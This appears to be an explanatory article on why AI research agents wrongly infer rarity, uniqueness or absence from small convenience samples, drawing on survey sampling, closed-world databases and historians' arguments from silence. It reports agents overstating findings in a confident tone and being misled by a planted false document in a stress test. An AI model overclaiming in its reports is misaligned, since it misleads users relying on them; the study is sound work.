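# Teaching AI research agents not to infer frequency or absence from convenience samples

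## What goes wrong when an agent treats its documents as the whole

A research agent is a language model that searches for documents, reads them over many steps and writes up what it found. People use such agents to survey a scientific literature, trace the history of an event, or find out whether anyone has already tried an idea. In their reports, agents sometimes claim that something is common or rare, that a case is the first of its kind, or that nobody has done a certain thing. These claims cover far more than the documents the agent read. Survey statisticians, historians and database theorists have all studied when a limited set of records supports such claims.

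In an invented example, a user asks an agent about accidents in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The agent runs a search and reads the 20 results. Nineteen describe spills, needle injuries and other mishaps inside a building. One describes a parcel of samples that leaked on its way to another laboratory. The agent writes that shipping accidents are "rare" and that the leaking parcel is "unique". All 20 documents are genuine and the agent has understood each of them, but they don't support either claim.

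Both words are about a target population, the full set of things a claim concerns, whether or not anyone has looked at them. Here that means every accident in such laboratories or in transit between them. The agent has a sample, the accidents described in its 20 documents. There may be fewer than 20 of these, since several news stories can cover one event. The selection process is everything that determined which accidents entered the sample. A worker had to notice the accident and report it, somebody had to write about it, and a search engine had to rank the page highly for the agent's query. Coverage is how much of the target population one could find by looking in the examined sources.

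Laboratory accidents are poorly documented. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, compiled 71 accidental or deliberate exposures from news stories, books, government releases and journals. An earlier review of papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, had found only three. Accidents go unreported because workers expect blame and laboratories fear for their funding, and newspapers mainly cover those that involve a death or negligence. Manheim and Lewis call their own list "a generously underestimated lower bound". *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* compared workers' questionnaire answers with official accident forms and found that 13 of the 29 accidents the workers described were missing from the official record.

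### How a research agent works

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces a research agent's work to three actions: search, fetch and stop. A search returns the top few results from a search engine, each with a title, an address and a short extract. A fetch retrieves the text of one page. The agent alternates between the two until it chooses to stop, then writes a report from the question and the evidence it has collected. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes research agents as converging on one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing, though products such as OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit differ in speed and citation style. Larger systems divide these tasks among several agents. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), an orchestrator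 sets the tasks, parallel readers extract snippets from possibly hundreds of documents, and an aggregator condenses the snippets into short reports. In all of these systems, the model writes from its context, which is the text available to it at that moment. The context contains what the searches returned but no count of what they missed. A search tool set to return 20 results returns 20 whether the web has 30 relevant pages or 30,000.

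### Random samples and convenience samples

If the agent had instead drawn its 20 accidents by lottery from a complete register, it would have had a random sample, which is a type of probability sample. *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* (Bailey and Brick, 2024) defines a probability sample as one where every unit in the population has a known, positive chance of selection. Because the chances are known, the agent could calculate the likely error. With one shipping accident in 20 draws, the standard 95% interval for the true share runs from about 0.1% to 25%. (On average, intervals calculated this way contain the true share in at least 95 of every 100 such lotteries.) Calling shipping accidents rare would therefore have been premature even with a perfect lottery. With 20 shipping accidents in 400 draws, the interval narrows to roughly 3% to 8%, and calling them rare starts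 to look reasonable.

The agent's actual 20 documents are a convenience sample, because they were examined for being easy to reach and their chance of selection is unknown. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Report of the AAPOR Task Force on Non-Probability Sampling* (Baker, Brick and colleagues, 2013) excludes convenience sampling from the methods that can support statistical inference, because no theory connects the sample to the population.

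The same 20 documents could come from populations with very different shares of shipping accidents. Chance aside, if a shipping accident is ten times less likely than an indoor one to reach the agent's results, the sample's odds of 1 to 19 correspond to odds of 10 to 19 in the population, so about a third of all accidents happen in transit. If it is ten times more likely to reach them, perhaps because couriers call the police and reporters like the story, the true share is about 0.5%. For this reason, AAPOR advises that reporting a margin of sampling error for a self-selected sample is misleading, and Langer (2026) repeated this guidance to a conference of pollsters.

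Reading more documents of the same sort does not fix this. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, sent out 10 million straw-poll ballots, got 2.3 million back and predicted the wrong winner of the presidential election. According to Baker and colleagues, the magazine had picked the right winner in every earlier election since 1920. George Gallup predicted the 1936 winner correctly with a quota sample, which is not a random sample either. So a convenience sample can be accurate, but the editors could not have known from the ballots alone whether theirs was.

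The contrast is somewhat weaker in real surveys because, even when pollsters contact people at random, who answers is not random. Bailey and Brick cite a Pew poll in which the share of young people was 10 percentage points below their share of the population. Pollsters can detect such a gap because they know the population's age distribution from other sources. The obvious benchmark for laboratory accidents would be an earlier list, but Manheim and Lewis found that every list they reviewed was incomplete.

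Human researchers make the same mistake. In *Characteristics and statistical analysis of university accidents in China*, Wu, Yang and Xu (2023) noted that no Chinese agency keeps such statistics, so they gathered 248 accidents from news outlets, official websites and published literature. They divided the yearly average of 49.6 by the country's 2,692 universities and reported an annual accident probability of 1.84% and a "probability of safety" of 98.16%. Their own data give reason to doubt these figures. Six less developed provinces and regions, with 6.74% of the country's students, accounted for one of the 248 accidents, when an even spread would give about 17. The count includes fires, suicides, homicides and sudden deaths, so it is hard to believe that some two million students had only one such event in five years. Thin reporting is a likelier explanation than exceptional safety, and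 it may also have affected the count of laboratory accidents, which was 10, or 4% of the total.

### Four kinds of claim

"Most laboratory accidents involve needles" is a frequency claim, a statement of how common something is. To justify it, an agent needs to count both needle accidents and all accidents in a complete list or a random sample. If it has neither, it needs a defensible account of how selection distorted the two counts.

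Calling an event rare means claiming that its frequency is below some level. That claim needs evidence that the sources would have shown more cases if there had been more. It also needs a denominator, which writers can easily omit when they use the word "rare". For example, if laboratories seldom ship pathogens, shipping accidents could be a small share of all accidents and still happen on a large share of shipments.

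Uniqueness looks like a fact about one case, and this is probably why it slips through so easily. Write $F(x)$ for "x is a shipping accident that released a pathogen" and $a$ for the leaking parcel. To call the parcel unique is to assert

$$F(a) \;\land\; \forall x\,\bigl(x \neq a \rightarrow \neg F(x)\bigr).$$

One good document establishes the left half. The right half, that no other member of the target population is $F$, is an absence claim about all the cases the agent has not seen. ("The first" is a little weaker, since it rules out only earlier cases.) A single further case refutes the absence claim, and shipping accidents provide several. Manheim and Lewis's list includes a 2003 transit accident in Columbus, Ohio, that exposed 50 Federal Express workers to West Nile virus, and a 2005 shipment of anthrax from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that exposed two workers. An agent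 that had found only the Ohio accident and called it unique would have drawn a false conclusion from an accurate document. A writer can also easily make a uniqueness claim true by narrowing the description until only one event fits, such as the only leak of that virus, from that courier, in that city. The claim is therefore worth making only if the writer fixes the description before looking for other events that fit it.

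Non-existence claims ("no courier has ever caught an infection from a parcel") don't have even one positive case to support them. They need either a complete list or a search that would very probably have found the thing if it existed, and justifying such a search requires some probability theory. A single overlooked case makes "unique" or "never" false, even though it would barely change a frequency estimate from a large sample.

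An agent is well calibrated if the confidence it states in these claims matches how often they prove true. If it states 90% confidence in each of a hundred claims that something is unique, and counterexamples are found for half of them, it is badly calibrated.

### When a missing entry means "no"

Sometimes a missing entry does show that a claim is false. In *On Closed World Data Bases*, the computer scientist Raymond Reiter (1977) describes two ways to read one. The closed-world assumption treats whatever the source does not list as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. To illustrate the first, Reiter imagines searching an airline's database for an entry that connects Vancouver with Toulouse by Air Canada flight 103, finding none, and concluding that the flight does not go there. This convention is practical because false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and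 nobody could use a timetable that listed every route an airline does not fly. But Reiter warns that it "presumes total knowledge about the domain".

The open-world reading is the right one for a newspaper archive. Editors print what they hear about and think worth printing, and many laboratory accidents are reported to the authorities but never reach the press. If a search of the archive finds no leaking parcels in 1998, the number that leaked that year is still unknown.

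A source can be complete for some kinds of fact and possibly incomplete for others, which *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) calls a locally closed world. The paper describes a software service whose record shows that it passed its tests but doesn't mention approval to deploy. If the record lists every approval, the service has not been approved; otherwise, the record isn't enough to tell.

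A source can also be complete and still not cover the whole question. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had the phrase "calibrated retrieval" in its title. It presents the same titles three times, none containing the phrase, and changes only the description of their source. If the titles come from the official index of the whole conference, the answer is no. If they come from the official index of the main track, the answer is unknown, even though that index is complete, because a paper in another track might have the phrase. If they are the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is also unknown. In general, an agent can answer "no" only if its source is complete for a scope that contains everything the question asks about.

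The agent in the laboratory example treated its 20 search results as complete, as Reiter treated the airline database. Min and colleagues call this error over-closure, which means answering "no" when the evidence is too incomplete to justify it. The opposite error, under-closure, is answering "unknown" when complete evidence justifies "no". An agent also fails its user if it cannot find a route in the airline's full timetable and replies that the route may still exist.

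### Why checking the citations does not catch it

This error is easy to confuse with fabrication. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations to sources that do not exist from citations to real sources that do not support the sentence. It quotes a test for the second fault in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. An agent could score 100% on that test and still call the leaking parcel unique, because the cited page does describe a leaking parcel and no page is cited for the part of the claim about all other parcels.

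Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *DeepFact* that checking reports citation by citation misses uncited claims, which often draw on several documents at once. Their catalog of errors accordingly has separate entries for a fabricated source, for biased sampling (their example is inferring global media trends from English-language news) and for generalizing beyond the population the evidence covers. In one report they examined, an agent had called reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, "the most promising approach" to scheduling construction projects under changing conditions. The expert who checked the sentence found recent surveys that praised the method but little evidence that it beat its rivals across the field, and marked the claim inconclusive.

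In their test set, Huang and colleagues found that 27.0% of the claims taken unaltered from agents' reports were unsupported. They had oversampled important claims and claims that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful, so the figure is not an error rate for research reports in general.

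## How a research agent comes to state too much

An accident must get through several steps to reach an agent's report. For an agent to take into account the 2003 West Nile virus accident in Columbus, for example, somebody must put a description of it online and a search engine must index the page. The agent must then enter a query that matches the page, and the page must rank near the top of the results. The agent must also read the part that mentions the accident and record it in its notes. If any of these six steps fails, the agent writes its report as though the accident had never happened.

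Biases at successive filters multiply. If each of the six filters lets indoor accidents through 1.5 times as readily as shipping accidents, an indoor accident is $1.5^6 \approx 11$ times as likely to reach the notes as a shipping accident. Someone who inspected only one filter might not think it badly skewed.

### Answering from training data

The training text of an agent's model is also a sample. It ends at a cutoff date, so the model has no later information unless somebody supplies it or the model searches, and sometimes the model answers without searching.

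On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later Brian Barrett, the executive editor of WIRED, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT, whose model had a September 2024 cutoff, replied that "Nicolás Maduro has not been captured" and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation. Perplexity answered that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and that Maduro was still president as of late 2025. Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

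ChatGPT seems to have denied the raid because its training data didn't mention it. That data ended more than 15 months before the raid, so the omission was no evidence of whether it happened. If the story sounded implausible, that was a reason to search. A model can notice this gap by comparing its cutoff with today's date, if it has both. Perplexity's answer even gave late 2025 as the date of its information, but still dismissed a question about January.

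Both products could search the web. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), infers that the fault lay in inconsistent decisions about when to search. Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time. Live searches take computing power and time, so platforms use automated routing to decide which questions need one. The routing may wrongly treat training data as sufficient. A Perplexity spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which CJR takes to mean that the question received less computation.

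The companies do not disclose how their routing works, so this explanation is an inference too. Marcus attributes the error to language models' knowledge stopping at the time of their training, with search and other tools added later. He also found that OpenAI had apparently patched the problem within hours. A patch would explain the correct answer on 5 January just as well as erratic routing.

Training data can also narrow the searches an agent does run. *SciExplore* (Tang, Fang et al., 2026) tested language models and agents on 103 expert-written scientific search tasks. It reports that human experts usually narrow a search with structured filters, while agents often guess an answer from what the model already knows and then search to confirm or refute it. An agent that works this way would be unlikely to look for an accident that its training data never mentioned.

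### What a search leaves out

Some accidents are never reported online, and search engines do not index every page about those that are. An agent cannot detect either gap from its results, because a list drawn from half the relevant pages looks like one drawn from all of them. It can only infer these gaps from outside knowledge, such as Manheim and Lewis's finding that laboratories under-report their accidents.

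The wording of the query excludes more documents. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) ran six agents on 830 difficult questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, in which human assessors had marked the documents sufficient to answer each question. All six used the same search engine, yet the average share of these marked documents that they retrieved ranged from 52.0% for gpt-oss-120b to 78.7% for GLM 5.1. gpt-oss-120b also searched more, with a median of 33 searches per question against 14 for GLM 5.1. Liu and Zhu therefore attribute the difference to the queries.

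One of their questions shows how a query can point a search at the wrong population. The answer was the state bird of Idaho, and one clue was that the state borders a region of a neighboring country. GLM 5.1 read this clue as allowing places outside the United States and settled on Uttarakhand in India. It then made the other clues fit and reported a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 worked through candidate US states and found Idaho with almost the same number of searches.

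Chance also affects which sources an agent sees. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) compared the queries from five independent runs on each question in BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts. On a scale where 1 means identical queries and 0 means no overlap, average similarity fell from 0.53 in the first round to 0.16 in the third. Two runs on the same question can therefore draw quite different samples, and an agent that sees only its own run can't know this.

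The search tool then returns only the highest-ranked results. In Liu and Zhu's experiment, it returned the top five, so a query did not return the page ranked sixth. An agent can try other wordings, but its results don't include a count of the pages left out.

These losses matter a great deal for questions with one findable answer. On 366 questions, only some of Liu and Zhu's agents retrieved a sufficient document. Agents answered correctly 73.8% of the time when they had retrieved one and 2.2% of the time when they had not.

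Frequency claims depend on finding many items. Tang and colleagues measured a similar ability in 18 of their tasks, which required a system to compile a comparison table for a research topic from many papers. The best system, OpenAI Deep Research, found 30% of the entries that belonged in the rows. At that rate, an agent surveying a field of 20 methods would find six, and its table would not show that 14 were missing. The systems tested were from 2025, and current agents may do better.

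### From the page to the final sentence

Agents read only part of what they retrieve. In Liu and Zhu's experiment, the search tool cut each result to 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, and an agent had to open the document to read the rest. Kimi K2.6's searches returned an average of 60.5 different documents per question, and it opened about one of them. Across the six agents, search extracts filled 66–85% of the context and opened documents filled 2–16%. A model can tell that it has only an extract, and it has a tool for fetching the whole page. But opening the page is not always enough. Tang and colleagues found that agents tended to rely on a paper's abstract and overlook details deeper in the paper that corrected it.

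Long searches can also overflow the agent's context. In Liu and Zhu's experiment, 38.0% of Tongyi DeepResearch's runs ended without an answer, nearly always for this reason. Designers therefore condense or discard what the agent has read. Liu and Zhu recommend removing duplicate extracts and dropping older ones once the agent has used them. The system in *Don't Stop Early* (2026) gives each step of a project the outputs of the earlier steps it depends on instead of the full history.

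Such measures save space, but they can remove the information needed to judge coverage. Suppose one model searches for shipping accidents and passes on a note about the leaking parcel, and another model writes the report. The second model has no way to determine whether the note came from one search or fifty, or whether any search used the word "courier". Only the designer can fix this, by having the system pass on a record of the queries with the findings. The loss of this information is a plausible cause of overclaiming, but neither Liu and Zhu's comparison nor the design in *Don't Stop Early* isolates the effect of that loss.

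Finally, the agent can drop the limits of its search when it writes up a finding, so that "One of the 20 results I read described a shipping accident" becomes "shipping accidents are rare". It can avoid this error if its notes still contain those limits. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) classified the failures in about 1,000 agent reports. It traced over 39% of those failures to the writing stage, especially to unsupported content in a professional tone, and over 32% to retrieval. These shares cover failures of every kind, so they do not show how often an agent infers rarity from a small sample.

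### Stopping early

An agent that suspects a gap can search again. Several studies have examined traces, the logs of an agent's queries, results and reasoning, to see whether agents do so. Tang and colleagues describe agents that gave up after a few attempts and took the lack of an immediate match as proof that the thing did not exist. The paper illustrates this over-closure with examples but does not report how often it happens.

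*DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding from another test, SeekBench, that search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before gathering enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. It also cites evidence that models may stop after a certain number of turns instead of checking whether they have found the decisive fact. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), an agent tended to settle on the first defensible explanation and write its report after one shallow pass. When an external program prevented it from stopping, it kept searching, and in one such run it reached the same answer as before.

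*DRNOISE* (2026) provides the clearest experiment, because its researchers changed only one document. They wrote 100 tasks that required an agent to work out the answer from scattered records. One task was to find the supplier that had a valid safety certificate on a given date and had delivered all three of its March shipments on time. For each task, they built two sets of records that led to the same answer, then added one ordinary-looking document that stated a wrong answer outright.

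GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 15.7%. Its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of tasks in which it retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%. It had found at least one truthful record in every task. It switched from the right answer to the planted one in 68 tasks, and it had retrieved a complete set in only 10 of them.

Shorter searches do not account for every error. The researchers read three of the failed traces. In one, the agent stopped before it had enough evidence, but in the other two it gave the planted answer after retrieving records that refuted it. GPT-5.4 normally worked from an incomplete set of records, which was often enough to answer correctly when there was no false document.

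The researchers also modeled how stopping limits verification. In a simple version of their model, an agent needs $m$ discoveries in turn to refute a false claim. Before each search it stops with probability $s$, and each search it runs brings the next discovery with probability $p$. With no limit on the number of searches, its chance of reaching the refutation is

$$\left(\frac{(1-s)\,p}{s+(1-s)\,p}\right)^{m}.$$

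The fraction is the chance that the agent makes another discovery before it stops. Finding a second leaking parcel would be enough to refute the claim that the first is unique. But if each search has a 2% chance of finding one and the agent has a 5% chance of stopping before each search, it finds one only 28% of the time. A larger search budget would not help, because the agent stops by its own choice.

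Liu and Zhu's traces seem to show the opposite. Their agents searched 1.9 to 2.9 times as long when their final answer was wrong as when it was right. Between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches brought no new evidence, and some of one agent's queries were malformed and never reached the search engine. Agents rarely found later what they had missed early. Liu and Zhu conclude that agents kept searching because they lacked the answer, and that their queries could not find it. Similarly, *Explore Before Committing* attributes about 78% of failed BrowseComp runs to agents that never established a reliable direction for the search.

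The kind of question probably explains much of the disagreement. Liu and Zhu's agents had to name a particular person, place or thing, so the lack of a candidate showed that the search was unfinished. The planted document in *DRNOISE* supplied a candidate, and searches became shorter. Similarly, if an agent searches for other leaking parcels and finds none, the absence claim "there are no others" already looks like an answer, and nothing prompts the agent to continue. But making it continue will help only if it also changes its queries.

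### Metacognitive myopia

Early stopping explains why an agent's sample is small, but not why the agent fails to say so. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) propose a reason for that failure. They take the term "metacognitive myopia" from the psychologist Klaus Fiedler, who argued that people use the information in front of them fairly accurately but are "almost blind regarding the history and validity" of it. On his account, people can weigh a sample carefully and still never ask how they came to have it, and he did not attribute this to laziness or limited mental capacity.

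Scholten and colleagues argue that language models have the same weakness. A sample rarely matches the world it came from, and a good statistical learner reproduces the patterns in its sample, including the distortions. Better processing of the sample cannot remove these distortions. Removing them would take what psychologists call monitoring (here, tracking how reliable the information is) and control (adjusting the output accordingly), both of which Scholten and colleagues believe language models lack.

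They derive five symptoms from this: models fail to discount invalid sources, treat repetition as further evidence, neglect base rates, favor whatever appears most often, and confuse patterns in a whole group with patterns in its parts. An agent with the second symptom might read five news stories about one laboratory accident and count five accidents.

Scholten and colleagues' example of programming forums is closest to the problem of absence claims. Experts answer the questions they can solve, while people who do not know the answer mostly say nothing, so selection removes them from the sample even though they belong to the target population. Training data from these forums therefore contains many solutions and few admissions of ignorance. The researchers suggest that this is why models invent nonexistent functions when given an unusual programming problem.

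Scholten and colleagues cite other researchers' studies of bias as evidence. Some of these found that models linked "he" to prestigious professions three to six times as often as "she", a larger gap than in actual employment. Scholten and colleagues use such results to argue that models do more than copy the biases in their training text. But a skewed output from a skewed sample does not show that the model ignored where the sample came from, since it may have considered this and corrected too little. Scholten and colleagues describe the last two symptoms as exploratory predictions.

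The experiments in *DRNOISE* partly support the theory. GPT-5.4 often accepted a direct statement without checking it against the records, much as the first symptom predicts. But it did take some account of the source. Among tasks it had previously answered correctly, it adopted the false claim in 84.0% when the claim appeared in a trade-publication review, and in 54.3% when it appeared in a hedged post by an anonymous forum user. Presenting the claim as an official audit report made almost no difference compared with the trade-publication review.

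Instructions mattered even more. In the run used for these comparisons, GPT-5.4 answered 12 of the 100 tasks correctly with the false document present. A general instruction to verify evidence raised this to 28, and an instruction that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 67. The researchers wrote the second instruction knowing what the trap was, so its result does not show what an ordinary prompt would achieve. When they put all the records into the context, GPT-5.4 answered 91 correctly despite the false document.

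So the model could take a claim's origin into account but often did not do so unprompted. That fits a milder version of the theory, in which models have some ability to monitor their evidence but use that ability unreliably. This is only indirect support for the theory as it applies to claims about frequency and absence, because the researchers added a misleading document and did not hide relevant ones. A more direct test would vary only the description of the source, as Min and colleagues did with their conference titles.

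### Do confident summaries pay?

Another explanation is that readers and graders prefer confident summaries, and developers train models to supply them. "Shipping accidents are rare" is shorter than a sentence about 20 search results and sounds more like a finding. Some scoring methods also do little to reward caution. Liu and Zhu followed the usual procedure for BrowseComp and marked every answer correct or incorrect, so an agent that admitted it had not found the answer scored no better than one that guessed wrong. A developer who optimized for such scores would have no reason to encourage that admission.

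That shows how an incentive could arise, but not that it causes overclaiming in research reports. To test it, researchers could show graders pairs of reports that differ only in whether they state the limits of the search, then check whether training on the graders' choices makes models leave the limits out. Liu and Zhu measured the effect of query wording with the search engine held fixed, and *DRNOISE* measured the effect of a false summary by adding one and comparing the results, but the preference for confident summaries is so far only a conjectured explanation for why agents overclaim.

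## Deciding when silence is evidence that something did not exist

When an agent searches for a second leaking parcel and finds nothing, there may have been no second parcel, or its record may never have reached the agent. Historians face the same problem when the surviving documents do not mention an event. They call it an argument from silence when someone concludes from this that the event did not happen. Some historians reject nearly all such arguments. Philosophers have used probability theory to work out when one deserves belief.

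### How silences enter the record

In *Silencing the past*, first published in 1995, the anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (2015) distinguishes four moments when silences enter history: when people create sources, collect them into archives, retrieve facts from them to write narratives, and decide in retrospect which events mattered. A laboratory accident could go missing from the record at any of these moments. A technician might not fill in the form, the university might throw out its old forms, a reporter writing about laboratory safety might leave the accident out, or later writers might consider it too minor to matter.

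Trouillot holds that silences differ in what it takes to correct them. He could tell the story of a forgotten colonel of the Haitian Revolution, a former slave, by rearranging known evidence from the documents he studied. He argues that the neglect of the revolution as a whole is harder to correct, because contemporaries found the revolution unthinkable while it was happening and the sources therefore already present it as insignificant. Similarly, another query may help an agent find an accident that one reporter overlooked, but not one that nobody wrote down.

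Trouillot also argues that power affects which events leave traces. If he is right, gaps in the record are not random, and an agent should expect an event to be least likely to leave a record where the people involved had reason to keep quiet or nobody listened to them.

*Inference from absence* (Wallach, 2019) quotes a similar chain of conditions from the historian David Henige. Somebody must witness an event and record it, the record must survive, and somebody must find and understand it. Henige thought that so much had been lost at these steps that arguments from missing records were "fatally weak".

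Digitization filters the record before an agent applies any filters of its own. In *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, Finn and Khosrowi examine chatbots that answer questions from an archive's holdings but can reach only what the archive has digitized. They cite 2024 figures for Archibot, the European Parliament's assistant, which bases each answer on at most 10 documents from a set of 75,000 quality-checked files, or 5% of the archive's 1.5 million. One user nevertheless wrote on LinkedIn that this history was "not intermediated" and "not filtered". Finn and Khosrowi recommend telling users at the outset how many documents an assistant draws on and of what type. Archibot's users could then see that an event missing from an answer might be in the other 95% of the files.

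### When a document's silence is telling

Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, lists three conditions for an argument from silence that John Lange drew in 1966 from handbooks of historical method: a surviving document does not mention the event, its author intended to list every event of that kind, and the author could not have overlooked the event.

Pliny the Younger's letters show why the author's intention matters. He wrote two detailed accounts of the eruption of Vesuvius for the historian Tacitus, and Wallach notes that neither mentions the destruction of Pompeii and Herculaneum. Pliny almost certainly heard of it, but he was not trying to record which towns were destroyed, so his silence is not evidence that they survived.

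Most of what an agent reads is more like Pliny's letters than a complete list. A news feature on laboratory safety might describe three accidents because three were enough for the story. A register that must by law include every accident comes closer to meeting Lange's conditions, as a complete airline timetable does for routes.

Few documents fully satisfy these conditions, but Lange thought an argument from silence could be worth making without being conclusive. He wanted a historian and a probability theorist to work out together how strong the inconclusive arguments are.

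### What a failed search does to the odds

People often warn against arguments from silence by saying that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Wallach credits the astronomer Martin Rees with coining the phrase, but Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces it to 1895, when the geologist Thomas Sheppard attributed it to his colleague Dugald Bell. Sheppard was disputing a theory that Danish pirates, not a glacier, had brought some of England's out-of-place boulders there as anchors. Two years later, Bell himself argued from absence. He wrote that if the sea had once covered the land, it "should have left traces of itself in innumerable localities", and geologists had found very few. Bell's two positions are compatible if a missing trace counts as evidence only when there was good reason to expect one.

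Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, proves a version of this. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that an event happened and $E$ the discovery of evidence for it. Stephens assumes that the searcher is not already certain of $H$, that the evidence is more likely to turn up if $H$ is true than if it is false, and that the searcher takes all background knowledge into account. If $P(E\mid H) > P(E\mid \neg H)$, subtracting each side from 1 gives

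$$P(\neg E\mid H) < P(\neg E\mid \neg H).$$

So an empty search is less likely if the event happened than if it did not. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

$$\frac{P(H\mid \neg E)}{P(\neg H\mid \neg E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(\neg E\mid H)}{P(\neg E\mid \neg H)}.$$

The last fraction is below 1, so finding nothing lowers the odds that the event happened. Taken literally, the slogan is false.

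Stephens's assumptions exclude some cases. Untouched snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited, unless a friend staying there likes to cover up bear tracks, since the snow would then look the same either way. Seeing no tracks is also not evidence if a person never looked at the snow, since they would see none whether or not a bear came. ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture fails for the same reason, because its training data could not have mentioned the raid.

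The proof gives the direction of the change but not its size. The philosopher Elliott Sober had analyzed the size in 2009, using fossils as his example. If two species share an ancestor, intermediate animals once existed, and failing to find a fossil of one is some evidence against a shared ancestor. But fossils are so rare that searchers would probably have found none even if the animals had existed. Wallach works through figures that other philosophers used with Sober's model, in which searchers have a 10% chance of detecting a trace that exists. Finding nothing is then only 1.1 times as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true. Sober thought the slogan survives because people see little harm in calling a small difference no difference.

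For an agent, the quantity to estimate is the detection probability $d$, the chance that its search would have found the thing if it existed. Assume for now that there are no false records, so that an agent searching for something that never happened is certain to find nothing. The rule becomes

$$\text{odds after finding nothing} = \text{odds before} \times (1-d).$$

Silence counts against an event to the degree that a record was to be expected had the event happened.

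Milstead's *Religion and Arguments from Silence* describes a method that the philosopher Timothy McGrew proposed in 2014 for estimating $d$ for a historical source. The method multiplies three probabilities: that the author would notice the event, that the author would record it after noticing it, and that the record would survive and come to the attention of historians today. Because each probability assumes that the previous steps succeeded, the steps need not be independent. If the event is initially as likely as not to have happened and each of the three probabilities is 0.9, the source's silence raises the probability that the event did not happen from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, that probability rises to less than 60%.

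### Two searches that find nothing

Suppose a user asks whether a certain laboratory lost a parcel of samples in 1998, and the agent begins with even odds. It estimates a chance of 0.8 that somebody recorded such a loss, 0.5 that the record survived, 0.3 that anyone digitized it, and 0.6 that the agent's searches would retrieve it. Then

$$d = 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.072.$$

After the search finds nothing, the odds that the laboratory lost a parcel are 0.928 to 1, so the probability falls from 50% to about 48%. Even if other queries were certain to retrieve any digitized record, $d$ would rise only to 0.12 and the probability would fall to 47%.

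Now suppose the laboratory had to enter every lost parcel in a public register, and a search of the register would find such a loss 95% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the odds of a loss fall to 0.05 to 1, and the probability falls from 50% to about 5%. In both cases the agent's notes might contain the same words, "no results found".

The agent will rarely know all four chances, but it can still set an upper limit on their product, $d$, because a product of probabilities cannot exceed the smallest of them. If only 30% of such records are online, $d$ is at most 0.3, and an empty search cannot lower a 50% chance that the thing existed to less than 41%.

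Some real figures fall between the two cases. Among laboratory-animal workers, official records lacked 13 of 29 accidents. If records elsewhere missed accidents at the same rate, a complete search of them would fail to find a given accident 45% of the time, and finding nothing would lower the probability that it happened from 50% to 31%. That is a substantial drop, but not nearly enough to conclude that the accident did not happen.

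The probability before the search matters too. If the agent had good reason to think a loss 95% likely, perhaps because a former employee described one, the register's silence would lower the probability only to 49%. If it thought a loss only 1% likely, the weak search would lower the probability only to about 0.9%. The agent could then fairly answer "probably not", but it should say that this is because such losses are uncommon, not because its search found nothing.

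### Second-hand silence

Many of the documents an agent reads summarize other documents, and this lengthens the chain. Milstead's main example is an argument by the Victorian writer Walter Cassels. The later historian Eusebius does not report that Papias, a second-century bishop, mentioned the Gospels of Luke and John, and Cassels concluded that Papias did not know them. For the argument to work, Papias must have been likely to notice the Gospels' authority and record it in a book that reached Eusebius, and Eusebius must have been likely to notice what Papias wrote and record it in a book that reached us.

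That makes six probabilities to multiply. If each is 0.95, Eusebius's silence raises the probability that Cassels was right from 50% to about 79%. If each is 0.6, the probability rises to only about 51%. An agent repeats Cassels's argument when it reads a review article, finds no shipping accident in it, and concludes that none of the papers it covers describes one. Unlike Cassels, the agent can shorten the chain of inference by opening those papers.

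### Where the numbers come from

Lange doubted that anyone could find the probabilities that arguments from silence require. A historical event may be the only one of its type, so there may be no similar events in which to count how often a record survived. Milstead accepts this and recommends trying the highest and lowest figures one could reasonably defend.

Duncan is more skeptical and thinks that whether people accept an argument from silence depends a good deal on the authority of the person making it. In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Silver Blaze", Sherlock Holmes concludes that a horse thief was no stranger because the stable's dog did not bark. Duncan points out that nobody told Holmes the dog was silent, and that he inferred it because no witness had mentioned a bark. The dog might have been drugged, as the stable boy was, or the witnesses might have slept through the noise. Watson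 and the police inspector raise none of these objections, which Duncan attributes to their trust in Holmes as an expert.

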